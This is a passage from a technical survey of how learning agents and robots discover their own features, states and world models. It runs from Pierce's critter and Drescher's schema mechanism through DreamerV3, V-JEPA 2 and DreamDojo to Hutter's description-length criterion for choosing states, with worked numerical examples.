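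Principal component analysis, one of the statistical tools that Pierce supplied, then reduces the 32 results to the few patterns of motion that account for most of the variation. In Pierce's run, the first pattern was turning on the spot and the second was moving forward. The critter looks for a command that produces each pattern to within 45 degrees. It found (−0.66, 0.74), which runs the treads in opposite directions, and (0.74, 0.68), which runs them together. From then on, it can write any command as

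u = u₀ (−0.66, 0.74) + u₁ (0.74, 0.68)

where u₀ sets how fast the robot turns and u₁ how fast it advances.

The critter kept only two patterns and dropped the third because no command produced it. The patterns' standard deviations were 1.61, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.15, so the third was nearly as large as the second, and size alone would not have justified stopping at two. When Pierce replaced the treads with a drive whose two signals already controlled turning and advancing, the critter arrived at the same pair of controls. For the roving eye, it found three controls. The method assumes that the effects of two commands add up when the robot carries out both at once.

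### Features that the motors can control

The critter still needs quantities that indicate where the robot is, which it finds by generating candidates and testing them. Pierce supplied a small set of operations, such as taking the minimum or maximum of a group, finding a reading lower than its neighbours, and tracking that low point as it moves around the ring. These operations produced 35 candidate features from the raw inputs.

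A feature y passes the test if the critter can predict how its own control signals change it, with a rule of the form

rate of change of y = m · u, with m not zero

The critter estimates m by linear regression and accepts the rule if the correlation is stronger than 0.6. If the rule fails for a control signal, the critter divides the robot's situations into contexts and fits a separate m in each.

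Of the 35, only the value of the tracked low point passed, which is the distance to a nearby wall. Turning leaves this distance unchanged. Advancing reduces it when the robot faces the wall and increases it when the wall is behind, so the effect can't be predicted without knowing the wall's direction. The critter therefore used the low point's place in the ring as the context, with 23 possible values. Advancing reduced the distance in ten of them, increased it in eleven, and made no difference in the two where the wall was directly to one side.

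Some of the credit for this belongs to Pierce, who gave the critter its only heuristic for choosing a feature's context, which was to try the feature's place in the layout. Without it, the critter would have had to search many possible contexts, which Pierce describes as resource-intensive.

The critter then builds behaviours from these rules, such as approaching a wall to a set distance and following it. These behaviours reduce the room to a set of recognisable places and paths. In one demonstration, the robot distinguished 12 views as it moved around the room, although a person chose which behaviour to run.

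Pierce acknowledges that the methods depend on actions having smooth effects almost everywhere, and on a world where nothing else moves and the robot stops as soon as its motors do. In a small room, the critter learned no wall-following behaviours. A poor set of feature operations may contain nothing useful, while a very general one produces a huge number of mostly useless candidates, so Pierce chose a set that suited this kind of robot. Each extra context also needs its own regression, and the critter has to spend enough time in each.

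### Learning thresholds and rules together

The critter learns smooth relationships through regression, but many useful facts about the world involve a threshold, such as the point at which a hand touches a block. Mugan's *Autonomous Qualitative Learning of Distinctions and Actions in a Developing Agent* continues this line of work with a learner called QLAP. At first, QLAP can tell only whether each variable is rising, falling or steady, and whether each motor signal is positive, negative or zero. It keeps statistics on every pair of events and builds a small probabilistic model for each pair in which one event follows soon after the other often enough.

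QLAP finds thresholds by trying to make these models more reliable. Whenever the first event of a model occurs, QLAP records the exact values of all the variables and whether the second event follows. It then looks for a value of some variable that separates the successes from the failures.

In the box, one such model would be "after the second button, channel 1 rises". If the agent presses that button equally often at all 11 positions, the model holds at ten of them and fails at the right wall, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 0.44 bits. A threshold on channel 1 at 0.5 would remove only 0.08 bits, but one at 0.95 removes all of it. The agent therefore adds 0.95 to its vocabulary, and can then try to predict the event "channel 1 passes 0.95" from other events or bring it about as a goal. This agent develops features and predictive rules together, whereas Pierce's critter settled its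 sensor layout before it fitted any action model.

QLAP turns reliable models into plans and combines the plans into larger actions. It practises actions that are neither too easy nor too hard for it, a form of curiosity that a later section covers. Mugan tested QLAP on a simulated robot with realistic physics. The robot sat at a table with one or two blocks, and other objects lay out of reach as distractions. It first explored without a task. Mugan then gave it tasks to test whether it had learned the states and actions they required, and reports that it could perform the tasks.

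However, the QLAP experiment started with much higher-level inputs than Pierce's. QLAP received variables for the positions of objects and the distances between them, because a robot in earlier work had learned to pick out and track moving objects. It also received motor signals that already corresponded to separate directions of movement. It assumes that every possible goal is one of its input variables, and that useful thresholds lie on single variables rather than on combinations such as the product of two.

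Keeping statistics on pairs of events is another obstacle, because there can be too many pairs. A camera image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 variables. With three events for each variable (starting to rise, starting to fall, becoming steady), there would be about 150 million ordered pairs to track.

### Inventing an item for something out of sight

Pierce's and Mugan's learners build their features from sensor readings. Gary Drescher's schema mechanism, from the late 1980s, could also add a latent variable to its model. Drescher took the idea from Jean Piaget's account of how infants learn that an object still exists when it is out of sight, and tested it in a small simulated world with a hand, an eye and a few objects.

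A schema consists of a context, an action and a result. The mechanism begins with schemas that have only an action. It compares how often each possible result occurs with and without the action, and creates a new schema for any result that the action makes more likely. It then looks for conditions under which the new schema works more reliably, and adds them to the context.

Sometimes no condition that the agent can sense makes a schema reliable. Suppose the box had a brake that occasionally locked the cart for a minute or so, and no channel showed it. "Cart in the middle, press the second button, cart further right" would then be an unreliable schema, but its failures would come in runs, so if it had just worked, it would probably work again. Drescher's mechanism responds by creating a "synthetic item", a new yes-or-no variable that stands for whatever makes the schema work. It switches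 the item on after a success and off after a failure, and estimates how long each state usually lasts. Other schemas can then use the item in their contexts, or predict it. If the brake clicked when it locked, and the agent had a microphone, the agent could learn that a click turns the item off. In Drescher's own example, the item stands for the presence of an object that the hand would touch if it moved to a certain place, whether or not the eye is looking there.

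The agent invents the variable, but Drescher designed the test that triggers the invention. The test works only if the hidden condition stays the same for a while. If the brake locked at random on each press, one successful press would not help the agent predict the next.

### When almost nothing is hidden

Bergman (1995) explains in *Learning Models of Environments with Manifest Causal Structure* that Drescher's method never deletes a schema, even one that has proved invalid, and relies instead on extensive statistics to decide which to create. This takes a great deal of memory and computing time. Bergman's alternative restricts the problem to worlds in which the agent can nearly always perceive the causes of what happens. In such a world, the agent doesn't need to invent hidden causes and can risk guessing.

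Bergman's agent watched a simplified Macintosh screen with two windows and learned what happened when it clicked on things. Whenever something changed unexpectedly, it proposed rules that combined the action, the change, and preconditions picked largely at random from what had been on the screen before. It tested each rule against experience and deleted those that failed too often. It also stored surprising events and went back to them, to give itself more chances to explain the rare ones. Bergman proves that this procedure converges on a good predictive model if the agent keeps encountering the relevant situations and little is hidden from it.

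The agent took 150,000 trials, or about six hours on an ordinary desktop computer, to learn which objects would be present after a click. It needed about 500 rules, of which about 350 had passed their tests. Its average error fell to about 0.8 wrong or missing predictions per click, versus about 3.5 for an agent that always predicted no change. Much of the remaining error was unavoidable. For example, when one window completely covers another, the agent cannot know what will appear when the top one closes. The agent also used the rules to plan, finding the two clicks that brought one window in front of the other.

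Guessing each rule took little computation, but the agent accumulated many rules. Bergman allowed 3,000 rules for each relation, and relations between pairs of objects, such as which window overlaps which, used nearly all of them on a screen with two windows. The rules also referred to particular windows, so the agent had to start learning again when it met two unfamiliar ones. To deal with this, Bergman added a separate procedure for generalising over similar rules.

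More importantly, Bergman had already done the agent's perceptual work by giving it the screen as a list of rectangles, with their types, relative positions and overlaps. Bergman considered giving it individual pixels but rejected this as impractical for learning high-level concepts. The choice of input also helped determine whether anything was hidden from the agent, since the same screen can be easy or hard to predict depending on what the agent perceives.

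### Robots that learn their own bodies

For all of these learners, a person kept the search manageable by choosing a small vocabulary of feature operations, tracked objects or rectangles. Neural networks that learn features from pixels, covered in the next section, have since replaced much of this manual choice. Researchers have continued to pursue Pierce's question about what a robot's motors do in work on robots that model their own bodies.

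An influential early example is the four-legged robot in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006). The robot inferred its own structure from the relation between its motor commands and sensor readings, then used the resulting model to work out how to walk. After the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a different gait.

In 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues took a more general approach in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*. Their network watches video of a robot carrying out random commands and learns how far each visible point of the body moves when a motor signal changes slightly. For a point p and a small change Δu in the motor signals,

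movement of p ≈ J(p) Δu

where J(p) is a table of sensitivities, called a Jacobian, which the network estimates from the image. Li and colleagues used the method to control several robots that differed in materials and in how their motors worked, with a single camera and without an engineer's model of any of the bodies.

The formula resembles how Pierce's critter described each motor command by the motion it caused across the sensors. But the critter averaged over every place the robot had been and kept one pattern per command. The network's J changes with the robot's pose, which matters for an arm or a soft hand, where the same motor signal has different effects depending on how the body is bent.

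In Hu, Lin and Lipson's *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), a robot also starts from video, using a short recording of its own movements to learn its shape and how its motors move it. It can plan with this model, and it can detect and recover from damage.

These systems handle far more complicated bodies than the early learners could, but their designers chose the networks and the form of the model. Li and colleagues' model assumes that small changes in the motor signals have roughly proportional effects, a local version of Pierce's smoothness assumption. The robots also receive their observations as images, which already specify which pixels are next to each other, whereas Pierce's critter had to work out the layout of its sensors from their readings.

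## Learning features by predicting what comes next

Pierce had to choose the operations from which the critter built its features, but a neural network can learn features without a list of such operations. Training gradually adjusts the network's millions of numbers, called parameters, to reduce a prediction error. If the distance to a wall helps to predict the next image, some combination of the network's internal quantities will usually come to track it, even though nobody specified that distance as a feature. But designers still choose what the network predicts, and that choice strongly affects the features it learns. Some have the network reconstruct the image, while others have it predict its own summary of the image.

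### One image in the loop

Suppose someone replaces the box's six channels with a camera that looks down on the track. A raw observation is now an image of, say, 64 by 64 pixels, and the buttons work as before. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent that learns from images like these. Its world model does four things at each moment t:

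hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) (update the memory)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ) (forecast the features)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) (encode the image)

x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ) (redraw the image)

Here x is the image, a is the action and z is the list of features. The recurrent state h is a list of numbers that the network carries from one moment to the next. The sign ~ means that a network outputs probabilities and the program draws a sample from them.

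Suppose the cart is in the middle of the track and the agent presses the second button. Before the next image arrives, the first network combines the old memory, the old features and the button press into a new h. From h alone, the dynamics predictor produces a forecast ẑ, which should put the cart a tenth of the track further right. When the image arrives, the encoder computes the actual features z from the image and h. The decoder then produces a reconstruction of the image from h and z. If the cart kept rolling after a press, a single image would not show its speed, but h could retain it from earlier images. The pair (h, z) is therefore the model's state. Oh uses the same four components to describe, in general, world models that can run forward.

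The agent imagines what might follow without using the encoder or decoder. It feeds the forecast ẑ back into the model as if it were z, together with a possible action, and repeats. Given five images of a maze or a four-legged robot and the full sequence of actions, DreamerV3's model can forecast the next 45 images. The agent learns its behaviour from imagined sequences like these, without needing to decode them into images.

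The training loss has three parts:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred is large when the model gives a low probability to the real image, the real reward r, or the real value of the flag c, which records whether the episode continued. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast p is from the encoder's output q and is zero if they are the same. Training treats whatever is inside the stop-gradient operator, sg, as fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the forecast towards the encoder's features, and L_rep, which has a tenth of the weight, moves the features towards what the model can forecast.

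In a simplified case, the encoder assigns 100% probability to one cart position, and the forecast gave that position 25%. The divergence is ln 4, about 1.39, so the two terms add 1.39 + 0.14 = 1.53 to the loss. If the forecast had given it 50%, the divergence would have been ln 2, about 0.69, which the formula raises to 1. Improving the forecast further would not lower the loss, so training then focuses on the images and rewards. Without this floor, the encoder could make its features easy to forecast by leaving information out.

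Hafner and colleagues explain that earlier versions needed a different weight on L_rep for each kind of scene. Three-dimensional worlds contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so they needed a higher weight to simplify the representation, whereas some games needed a lower one because a few pixels can decide the outcome. With the floor and the small weight, one setting works for both.

Redrawing the image still favours large objects over small ones. If the cart covers 40 of the 4,096 pixels, a decoder that left it out and drew everything else correctly would get only about 1% of the image wrong.

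### Two ways to a Minecraft diamond

DreamerV3's best-known test was Minecraft, a video game set in large, randomly generated worlds. To get a diamond, a player must obtain a series of 12 items, such as a stone pickaxe and then an iron one. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks and gave the agents no recordings of human play. Every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. The researchers did make blocks easier to break, because an agent acting partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

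DreamerV3 learns its features from an image-redrawing signal and from reward-related signals. In experiments on 14 tasks that stopped one or the other from shaping the features, performance depended mainly on the image-redrawing signal. Most of what the features capture therefore comes from the observations and would be available for other goals.

For the next version, Dreamer 4, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train an encoder and decoder to redraw video frames with up to 90% of their patches missing. They then freeze both and train a separate network to forecast the features. In DreamerV3, features that were hard to forecast added to the encoder's loss, whereas Dreamer 4's features depend only on what helps to redraw frames. Part of the Dreamer 4 encoder's loss is LPIPS, a score that other researchers developed to approximate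 human judgements of visual similarity, so a human standard of what matters in an image influences the features.

The forecasting network learns by removing noise. Training mixes the true features z with random noise,

z̃ = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · z

and the network has to recover z from z̃, the earlier frames and the actions. When τ is near 0, it sees almost pure noise and can do little better than guess the average, so the loss gives those cases a lower weight, 0.9τ + 0.1. To imagine a new frame, the network starts from noise and cleans it up in four passes.

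Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, without acting in the game during training. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which had learned from 270,000 hours of automatically annotated video, seldom got beyond making sticks. An agent built on the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes but never got a diamond.

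This 0.7% isn't directly comparable to DreamerV3's 100%. DreamerV3's figure is the share of agents that found at least one diamond during a very long period of trial and error. Dreamer 4's is the share of single hours of play in which it found one. Dreamer 4 also had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard, but it had recordings of people who knew the game, and the researchers gave it a sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond.

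In another test, people attempted 16 tasks inside each model's simulation of Minecraft, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and five in Oasis, the best of the earlier models tested. Oasis often generated large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

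### Predicting a summary of the image

Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that a model should not have to predict pixels. Much of an image, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and doesn't matter for action. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder to turn an image or part of one into a list of numbers called an embedding. A JEPA predicts embeddings from other embeddings, without a decoder.

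Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. Training removes patches from a clip and minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip and y is the whole clip. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ tells the predictor where the missing patches were. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the missing patches. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose parameters follow those of E slowly, as a running average.

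*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) explains that this family of models hides the same regions throughout a clip, so at this stage the model fills in missing regions more than it predicts what comes next. It also receives no actions.

Assran and colleagues tested the features by freezing the encoder and training a small classifier on its output with human labels. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips in which people do things with everyday objects, the classifier identified the action correctly 77.3% of the time. The encoder's training data had included unlabelled videos from that collection.

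To make the model useful for acting, the researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm. It takes the current embedding, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. The researchers call the video unlabelled because it came without rewards or task descriptions, but it included the gripper's position in every frame, and they computed the actions from those positions.

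The robot gets its goal as a photograph. It samples many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and looks for the one whose final embedding is closest to the goal's. After carrying out the first action, it takes a new image and plans again. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm moved to within 4 cm of its target in three reaching tasks. It could also pick up objects and put them elsewhere, but for this the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and fixed how long the robot should pursue each one. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) also builds robot control on predictive visual features.

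Some evidence favors prediction over reconstruction for learning features. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study of video models which concluded that prediction, not reconstruction, made their features informative about actions. This is compatible with the result that DreamerV3 relies on reconstructing images, because that experiment compared reconstruction with learning from rewards and did not try predicted embeddings as a substitute.

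The two lines of work also have more in common than this dispute suggests. Zhu distinguishes models that predict observations from models that predict latent representations, or features, and both DreamerV3 and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 belong to the second group. The robot uses its predictions to plan each action, while DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from imagined sequences and does not look ahead when it chooses an action. The two models also differ in what prevents their features from becoming uninformative.

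### When every image gets the same embedding

A model that predicts its own embeddings can lower its loss without making better predictions. Suppose the encoder gives each image of the track a single number, k times the cart's position, and the predictor is off by 0.02 of the track on average. The loss is then 0.02k, so halving k halves the loss. With k = 0, the loss is zero and every image has the same embedding, which researchers call representational collapse. Training a decoder to reconstruct the images prevents this, because it can't reconstruct different images from identical embeddings.

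V-JEPA 2 relies on an asymmetry between the two sides of its loss. Because of the stop-gradient, training cannot lower the loss by pulling the targets towards the predictions. The targets change only as the running average catches up:

new θ̄ = m θ̄ + (1 − m) θ

where θ and θ̄ are the parameters of the encoder and its slow copy, and m is slightly below 1. This works in practice, but a constant embedding would still have zero loss, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that no analytical guarantee keeps training away from it.

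Another remedy is to put a requirement on the embeddings themselves. Two methods from 2021, VICReg and Barlow Twins, require each number in the embedding to vary across images and different numbers not to duplicate one another. SIGReg, the more recent method behind the Gaussian requirement in Klindt and colleagues' proof, constrains the shape of the whole distribution. It picks random directions a, projects the embeddings zᵢ of a batch of n images onto each, and tests whether the results follow a standard bell curve. The penalty for one direction is

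∫ |(1/n) Σ exp(i t ⟨zᵢ, a⟩) − exp(−t²/2)|² exp(−t²/2) dt

The average over the batch is the batch's characteristic function, which uniquely identifies a distribution, and exp(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of the standard bell curve. If the encoder outputs only zeros, the average is 1 for every t, and the penalty is √(2π) − 2√π + √(2π/3), or about 0.41. The penalty is close to zero for a large batch that follows the standard bell curve in that direction.

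Kuhn and colleagues applied SIGReg to video in LeVJEPA, which needs no slow copy, stop-gradient or predictor. LeVJEPA matched or beat V-JEPA 2 at three model sizes with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. The researchers trained all the models on the same fairly small collection of action videos, so the comparison is limited evidence of how LeVJEPA would fare against the full-sized V-JEPA 2. Discarding 95% of the patches in each clip saved much of the computation and raised accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 33.9% to 47.6%.

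LeVJEPA's loss makes the embedding of the whole clip similar to the embeddings of smaller, recoloured crops from the same stretch of time, which is very different from predicting what comes next. The designers chose these alterations, which determine what the encoder learns to ignore. If the alterations included changes in brightness, for example, the loss would push an encoder trained on the box towards ignoring the lamp.

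Ruling out a constant embedding does not guarantee useful features either. Suppose an encoder learns from films of many boxes, each with different wallpaper. If the encoder has limited room, it could do well by describing the wallpaper and leaving out the cart. The embeddings would be well spread because the wallpaper differs between films, and easy to predict because it never changes within a film. *MotionJEPA* (2026) tries to prevent "temporal feature collapse" by making the embeddings capture visual changes, and *AVL-JEPA* (2026) focuses on the loss of information about causal dynamics.

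### Actions that nobody recorded

Most video has no record of motor commands, so a model trained on it cannot learn what a particular action would do. One solution is to infer a stand-in for the missing action from the images.

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, do this at Nvidia with 44,711 hours of first-person video of people handling objects, nearly all of it crowdsourced. One network sees two successive frames, fₜ and fₜ₊₁, and compresses them into a list â of only 32 numbers. A second network gets the first frame and â, and has to redraw the second frame. The loss is

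−ln p(fₜ₊₁ | â, fₜ) + β KL[q(â | fₜ, fₜ₊₁) ‖ p(â)]

with β set to one millionth. A frame has 76,800 pixels, so 32 numbers cannot hold a copy of it. The second network already has the previous frame, so the best use of â is to describe what changed. The researchers call it a latent action.

For a film of the box, â could be a single number, with one value for a step left, another for a step right and a third for no movement. But if the lamp flickered, its brightness would also help to redraw the next frame, so â might include it too. The method finds changes whether or not the person in the video caused them. In first-person video, Gao and colleagues found that the latent actions mainly captured what people did, and that similar movements by humans and robots received similar values.

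DreamDojo starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, an existing video generator, and learns to predict video given these latent actions. It then needs less data from a particular robot, including the actual commands, to learn what that robot's motors do. Jim Fan of Nvidia describes this as separating "how the world looks and behaves" from "how this particular robot actuates", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*.

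To test whether latent actions help, Gao and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the model before training it on robot data. They scored its predictions on new objects and actions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy. On one test set, the model scored 19.95 decibels with no human video and 19.92 with human video but no actions. Latent actions raised the score to 20.34, and hand positions measured with a headset raised it to 20.47, so latent actions gave about three quarters of the benefit of measured ones. Human video without actions did help somewhat on a second test set. All the gains are modest, since 0.4 decibels corresponds to roughly 9% less squared error. Volunteers saw a clearer difference in unfamiliar scenes, where they preferred the physics of the larger DreamDojo model to that of the original generator in 73.5% of comparisons.

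Dreamer 4 is a simpler alternative when a few recordings do include actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but gave it the mouse and keyboard inputs for only 100 of them. By the same measure of pixel accuracy, it achieved 85% of the improvement that came from having all the inputs. When they gave it inputs only for the game's ordinary landscapes, it still achieved 76% of the improvement in two other regions that look very different. It seems a model can learn much of how a world behaves by watching, and then needs relatively little experience to connect that knowledge to its controls.

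### How many numbers does a scene need?

DreamDojo's designers chose to represent an action with 32 numbers, and V-JEPA 2's encoder describes each robot frame with 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers. One or two numbers would be enough for the track. In *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to estimate the right number from video.

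Researchers trained a network to predict the next frames of a filmed system from a compressed description, then used the geometry of those descriptions to estimate how many variables the system has. If the descriptions of all the frames lie along a curve, one number is enough to locate a frame, while a surface requires two. For a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another, the estimate was 4.7. The true number is four, the angle and speed of each arm, so the estimate is close for a method that uses only pixels, although it would round to five. A second network then compressed the descriptions further. Two of the resulting variables roughly matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not interpret the others.

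Later theory, such as Klindt and colleagues' proof, assumes the number of latents is known. Large video models use far more numbers than the scene needs, so their designers don't have to work out how many are necessary. The extra numbers do little harm to prediction, but they leave the agent without a short list of the features that matter. Even with the right number of latents, each one could be an arbitrary mixture of those features. A network can also predict accurately without having found the laws behind its data, as an experiment with orbits in a later section illustrates.

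### Whether objects have to be built in

People usually describe the track as a cart, a lamp and two walls. The features in an ordinary encoder aren't divided by object, and information about the cart may be spread over all of them. Some researchers therefore give the network a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers meant to describe one object.

In slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, the slots compete for parts of the image. The network computes a score s for how well each part fits each slot, and slot k receives the share

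exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

of that part. If a patch of the cart has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three slots, the first slot gets 79% of it and the others about 11% each. Each slot then updates its description from the parts it received, and the competition repeats a few times. The shares for each part add up to 1, so the slots tend to specialise. A model can then predict how each object moves and how objects affect one another. AXIOM, a system in the next section, also represents its world as objects.

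The argument for building in objects is that networks without built-in objects still handle them poorly. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained general-purpose video models on 300 to 30,000 hours of first-person video. The models had to generate the next 16 frames from one frame and a detailed record of the person's body movements. The researchers measured how well the outlines of hands and handled objects in the generated frames overlapped with those in the real video.

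More data improved both the hands and the objects, but the hands came out much better. In one example, the model put the hands almost exactly where they belonged, while the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. Drawing the body's skeleton in the model's input brought the hands close to their limit with far less data. The objects also stopped improving, but at a much lower level. This fits LeCun's argument that pixel-based training gives too little weight to small things that matter for action.

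Dong and colleagues nevertheless reject slots and similar designs as a remedy, arguing that these give up the scalability of general-purpose networks and do not carry over to first-person video. They instead changed the training to concentrate on the movement of handled objects. This was the only change they tried that raised the level at which the objects stopped improving, and a large gap remained.

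Other results suggest that models can partly learn to represent objects without having them built in. Kuhn and colleagues found that LeVJEPA's features for individual patches cleanly separated an animal from the furniture around it, although the loss applied only to a summary of the whole clip. V-JEPA 2 showed no comparable organisation, and its successor V-JEPA 2.1 achieved it with an additional loss on patches. But finding an animal's outline is easier than predicting what happens when someone picks the animal up. The results from 30,000 hours of video are more relevant to that harder problem, and they make it doubtful that more data alone will solve it, though they don't show that slots would solve it either.

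### What the designers still decide

All of these systems learn their features, whereas Pierce and Bergman had to supply some of theirs. Designers still make most of the other choices.

| System | What it trains on | What the loss asks for | A size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | The agent's own play | Redraw the image; forecast features and reward | 12 to 400 million parameters |
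| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of human play | Redraw frames with missing patches; then forecast their features | 256 groups of features per Minecraft frame |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over a million hours of internet video | Predict the embeddings of missing patches | 1,408 numbers per patch |
| DreamDojo | 44,711 hours of human video, then robot data | Infer latent actions; then generate the video | 32 numbers per latent action |

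Human choices can shape even a large training set. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of video for scenes that resembled those in four smaller collections, which people had assembled for research on human actions. In a comparison using that source alone, the filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. They also set by hand how often training drew on each source. The model trained without labels at this stage, but on video that people had selected partly for its resemblance to the tests.

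Of the four systems, only DreamerV3 gathers its own experience and keeps revising its model as it does so. It explores to earn rewards that people defined, and its revisions change only the values of the model's parameters. If a second cart were added to the box, DreamerV3 could adjust its existing features to represent the cart, but it could not add a new part to its model.

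## Choosing the states and parts of the model

An agent that chose its own model structure would have to decide how much of the past to remember and how many parts the model should have. Researchers have partly automated both decisions, usually by giving the agent a score that weighs accuracy against complexity.

### Deciding what to remember

Suppose an agent watches a light that repeats the pattern off, off, on, on, which it records as 0, 0, 1, 1. It can't predict the next bit from the last one alone, because a 0 is followed by another 0 half of the time. It can always predict the next bit if it remembers the last two.

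*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) describes the choice of states as a map Φ from histories, which here include rewards, to states, so that s = Φ(h). If two histories lead to the same state, the agent treats them as the same situation. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, Φ can return the current board and ignore how the game got there. For objects that obey classical physics, it can return the last two observations, because two successive positions reveal a speed. Φ could also return the whole history. This loses no information, but no state occurs twice, so the agent can't learn from repetition.

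A good map produces states that let the agent predict the next state and reward from the current state and action alone. Researchers call a problem with this property a Markov decision process and have efficient methods for solving small ones. Before Hutter's work, people had usually designed the states by hand. He wanted a formula that would let a program compare maps using only the agent's own experience.

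The formula is based on description length. A model that captures a real pattern lets us write the data down more briefly, but we also have to write down the model. The best model is the one with the shortest total. (The universal prior rests on the same idea.) Hutter's version is

Cost(Φ | h) = CL(s | a) + CL(r | s, a) + CL(Φ)

CL stands for code length, in bits. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the state sequence given the actions, and the second is the number needed to encode the rewards given the states and actions. The third is a penalty for a complicated map, which *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) did not yet include.

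To calculate the first term, the agent takes each combination of state and action and lists the states that followed. If the combination occurred n times and there are m possible next states, the list costs

n H + ((m − 1)/2) log₂ n

H is the entropy of the next state, which is 0 if the same state always follows and 1 if two states are equally likely. The rest of the formula is the number of bits needed to record the frequencies. A sample of n cases determines a frequency only to within about 1/√n, so ½ log₂ n bits are enough for each one, and the last needs no bits because it follows from the others. The agent codes rewards in the same way, with a separate list for each combination of state, action and next state.

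### What a longer memory costs

The agent can apply this formula to 100 steps of the light. Suppose its reward always equals the current bit and its only action is to wait. For simplicity, we treat the record as a loop, so each transition occurs equally often.

| Cost in bits | Last bit | Last two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next state | 100 | 0 |
| Frequencies of the transitions | 5.6 | 27.9 |
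| Rewards | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Total before the penalty for Φ | 114.9 | 37.2 |

If the state is the last bit, each of the two states occurs 50 times and leads to either state equally often, so encoding the transitions takes 50 bits per state. If the state is the last two bits, there are four states, and each has only one successor. The agent then has more frequencies to record, but this adds far fewer bits than it saves by removing the uncertainty.

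A ten-bit memory would also score 37.2. Only four different ten-bit windows occur in this pattern, so the agent still has four states. The shorter memory is better only because its penalty for Φ is smaller.

If the agent remembers the whole history, each of the 100 states occurs once. Since log₂ 1 is 0, the formula gives a code length of zero before the penalty. Hutter notes that coding by frequencies breaks down when no state repeats. A variant of the code avoids this by adding one bit for every possible successor of each state, to record whether it ever occurs. Remembering everything then takes about 10,000 bits, because each of the 100 states has 100 possible successors. Remembering only the last two bits takes 24.

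A longer memory adds more to the code length when the observations are less regular. In Hutter's example, the observations are fair coin flips and the reward depends on the last two. After 100 flips, the code length is 210 bits with no memory, 223 with a memory of one flip, 156 with two and 246 with three. (The example leaves out the penalty for Φ and assumes that the reward depends only on the state.) The three-flip memory contains everything the agent needs, but it does worse than no memory because the agent has to estimate many frequencies from little data. After 1,000 flips, the three-flip memory does better than no memory, with 1,279 bits against 2,015, but the two-flip memory is still best with 1,096.

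### States that serve one reward

Hutter's formula penalizes the code length of states and rewards but not of observations, so an agent with a camera doesn't need to predict every pixel. The reward determines which details matter. Hutter points out that small visual details are irrelevant when driving a car but very important when checking whether a painting is a copy.

The result is a task-sufficient model, one that keeps what a particular task requires and drops the rest. In the box, if the agent's reward is the bell that rings at the lamp, the states can omit the room temperature. If there is no bell and the reward never changes, the smallest model has a single state, and the agent has no reason to learn that the cart exists.

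Even with the bell, a crude model may score better under the formula than a more accurate one. Suppose the agent chooses at random between the two buttons and waiting, and compares two maps. One has a state for each of the cart's 11 positions, and the other has only "at the lamp" and "elsewhere". The 11-state map makes every result predictable, but it has 33 combinations of state and action, each with 11 possible successors. After 1,000 actions, it takes about 890 bits. The two-state map takes about 180, although it doesn't distinguish between a cart one step from the lamp and a cart ten steps away.

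Under this criterion, including the positions gives a net benefit only after about 10,000 actions, or about 2,800 with the variant code. An agent using the criterion therefore adds detail as its evidence grows, but early on it may lack the states it needs to reach the lamp efficiently.

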